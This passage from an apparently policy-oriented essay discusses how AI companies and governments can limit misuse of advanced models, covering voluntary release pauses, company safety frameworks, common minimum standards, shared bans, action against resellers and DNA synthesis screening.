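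On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore hold back without an unconditional promise to do so. But customers and rivals can't rely on a voluntary pause as they could on a binding rule, because the company can end it whenever it likes.

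Google DeepMind also wrote in the February 2025 version of its safety framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. This is a test of marginal risk, because a model that adds nothing to existing tools would not qualify. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for later releasing its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against this framework, although the framework did not require one.

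In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", which would be a reason to go first even if the immediate benefit is small. Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and they become more interested in a practice when job candidates turn them down for lacking it. In the three-company example, the first safeguard would then be worth much more than 10 units, because it would make the second and third more likely.

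Amodei draws on his own experience of recruitment, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Wider evidence is at least consistent with it. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks for advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Some of those companies may have been preparing for new laws instead of copying a competitor, and a published framework isn't the same as a working safeguard.

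### Common minimum safeguards

If a rule requires every provider to adopt a safeguard, no provider has to adopt it before its rivals do. Compulsory immobilisers in European cars worked this way, but older cars without them eventually wear out, while models already downloaded without the safeguard remain usable.

Existing laws fall well short of a common minimum for safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but each developer chooses its own safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of requirements.

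These laws cover many of the leading companies, but neither sets a minimum success rate for a classifier or requires identical checks on customers. They also have limited effect on open-weight models. The European code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor misuse once a model is released, and encourages safeguards and documentation before then. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules on generative AI covered open-weight models but dealt mostly with content, copyright and users' rights.

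Stronger standards were still proposals at the end of November 2026. Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. *People must remain in control of the future* set out OpenAI's starting point for shared standards. Companies could also act without a new law. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a body to set industry standards, according to a report in The Information that 李 relayed in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the companies should start even if the government did not take part.

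A voluntary body would be quicker to set up, but some companies may not join, which could be its main weakness. In the three-company example, harm falls from 300 to 280 if two companies follow the standard, and to zero if all three do. The standard can also be too low to matter, since the company with the weakest safeguards has to agree to it.

### Shared intelligence and action against resellers

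Companies can warn one another about banned users, making it harder for those users to start again elsewhere. Much of this sharing is voluntary. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Privacy law limits what companies can share about individuals, and competition law limits how they can agree to treat those people.

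Sharing bans between providers could make each ban much more effective. Suppose each of three providers has a 30% chance of catching a misuser before the job is finished. If they share nothing and the misuser starts again with the next provider after each ban, all three must catch the misuser to stop the job, a 2.7% chance (0.3^3). If one ban applied everywhere and providers could always recognise the person, the chance would be 30%.

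Mistaken bans would spread in the same way. Suppose each of three providers wrongly bans 1% of its honest customers, independently of the others. An honest customer who uses all three currently has a one in a million chance of losing access to all of them. With automatic sharing of bans, the chance is about 3%. Sharing the evidence behind a ban and letting each provider decide for itself would therefore be better, even if it is slower.

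Providers can also limit displacement by acting against resellers. A reseller who supplies several companies' models can give a banned user a new way into all of them, so shutting down one reseller may affect more misuse than banning its customers one at a time. Selling access without permission generally breaches the provider's terms, which lets the provider close the reseller's accounts. Selling stolen keys is also a crime in most countries. However, providers can act only against the resellers they find, and many operate in countries where an American company would struggle to bring a case. Closing accounts also achieves little if the people behind them can return unrecognised, as the operator of the chikungunya research platform did.

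### Screening DNA orders

Some checks apply whichever AI model a person used. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from a genetic sequence would probably need synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Many companies compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying the DNA. Someone who switches from a guarded chatbot to an open-weight model still faces the same checks.

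Much of this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders and customers, and have said they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Britain's 2024 guidance is not binding. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework in May 2025, and a White House plan that July called for an enforceable requirement. Even if enforceable, a rule tied to federal funding wouldn't cover private buyers who receive none.

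Comparison with known sequences also works less well for new designs that don't closely resemble anything on the list, so suppliers have to update their software as AI tools for designing proteins improve. A larger problem is that some suppliers don't screen orders at all. If four fifths of the market does, honest scientists will mostly buy from suppliers that screen, but a determined misuser needs to find only one that doesn't. Screening by a single DNA supplier therefore has the same weakness as a safeguard on a single AI model. But a supplier has to make and ship every order, so a government can still impose screening on suppliers within its borders, whereas it can't add a safeguard to a model that people have already downloaded.
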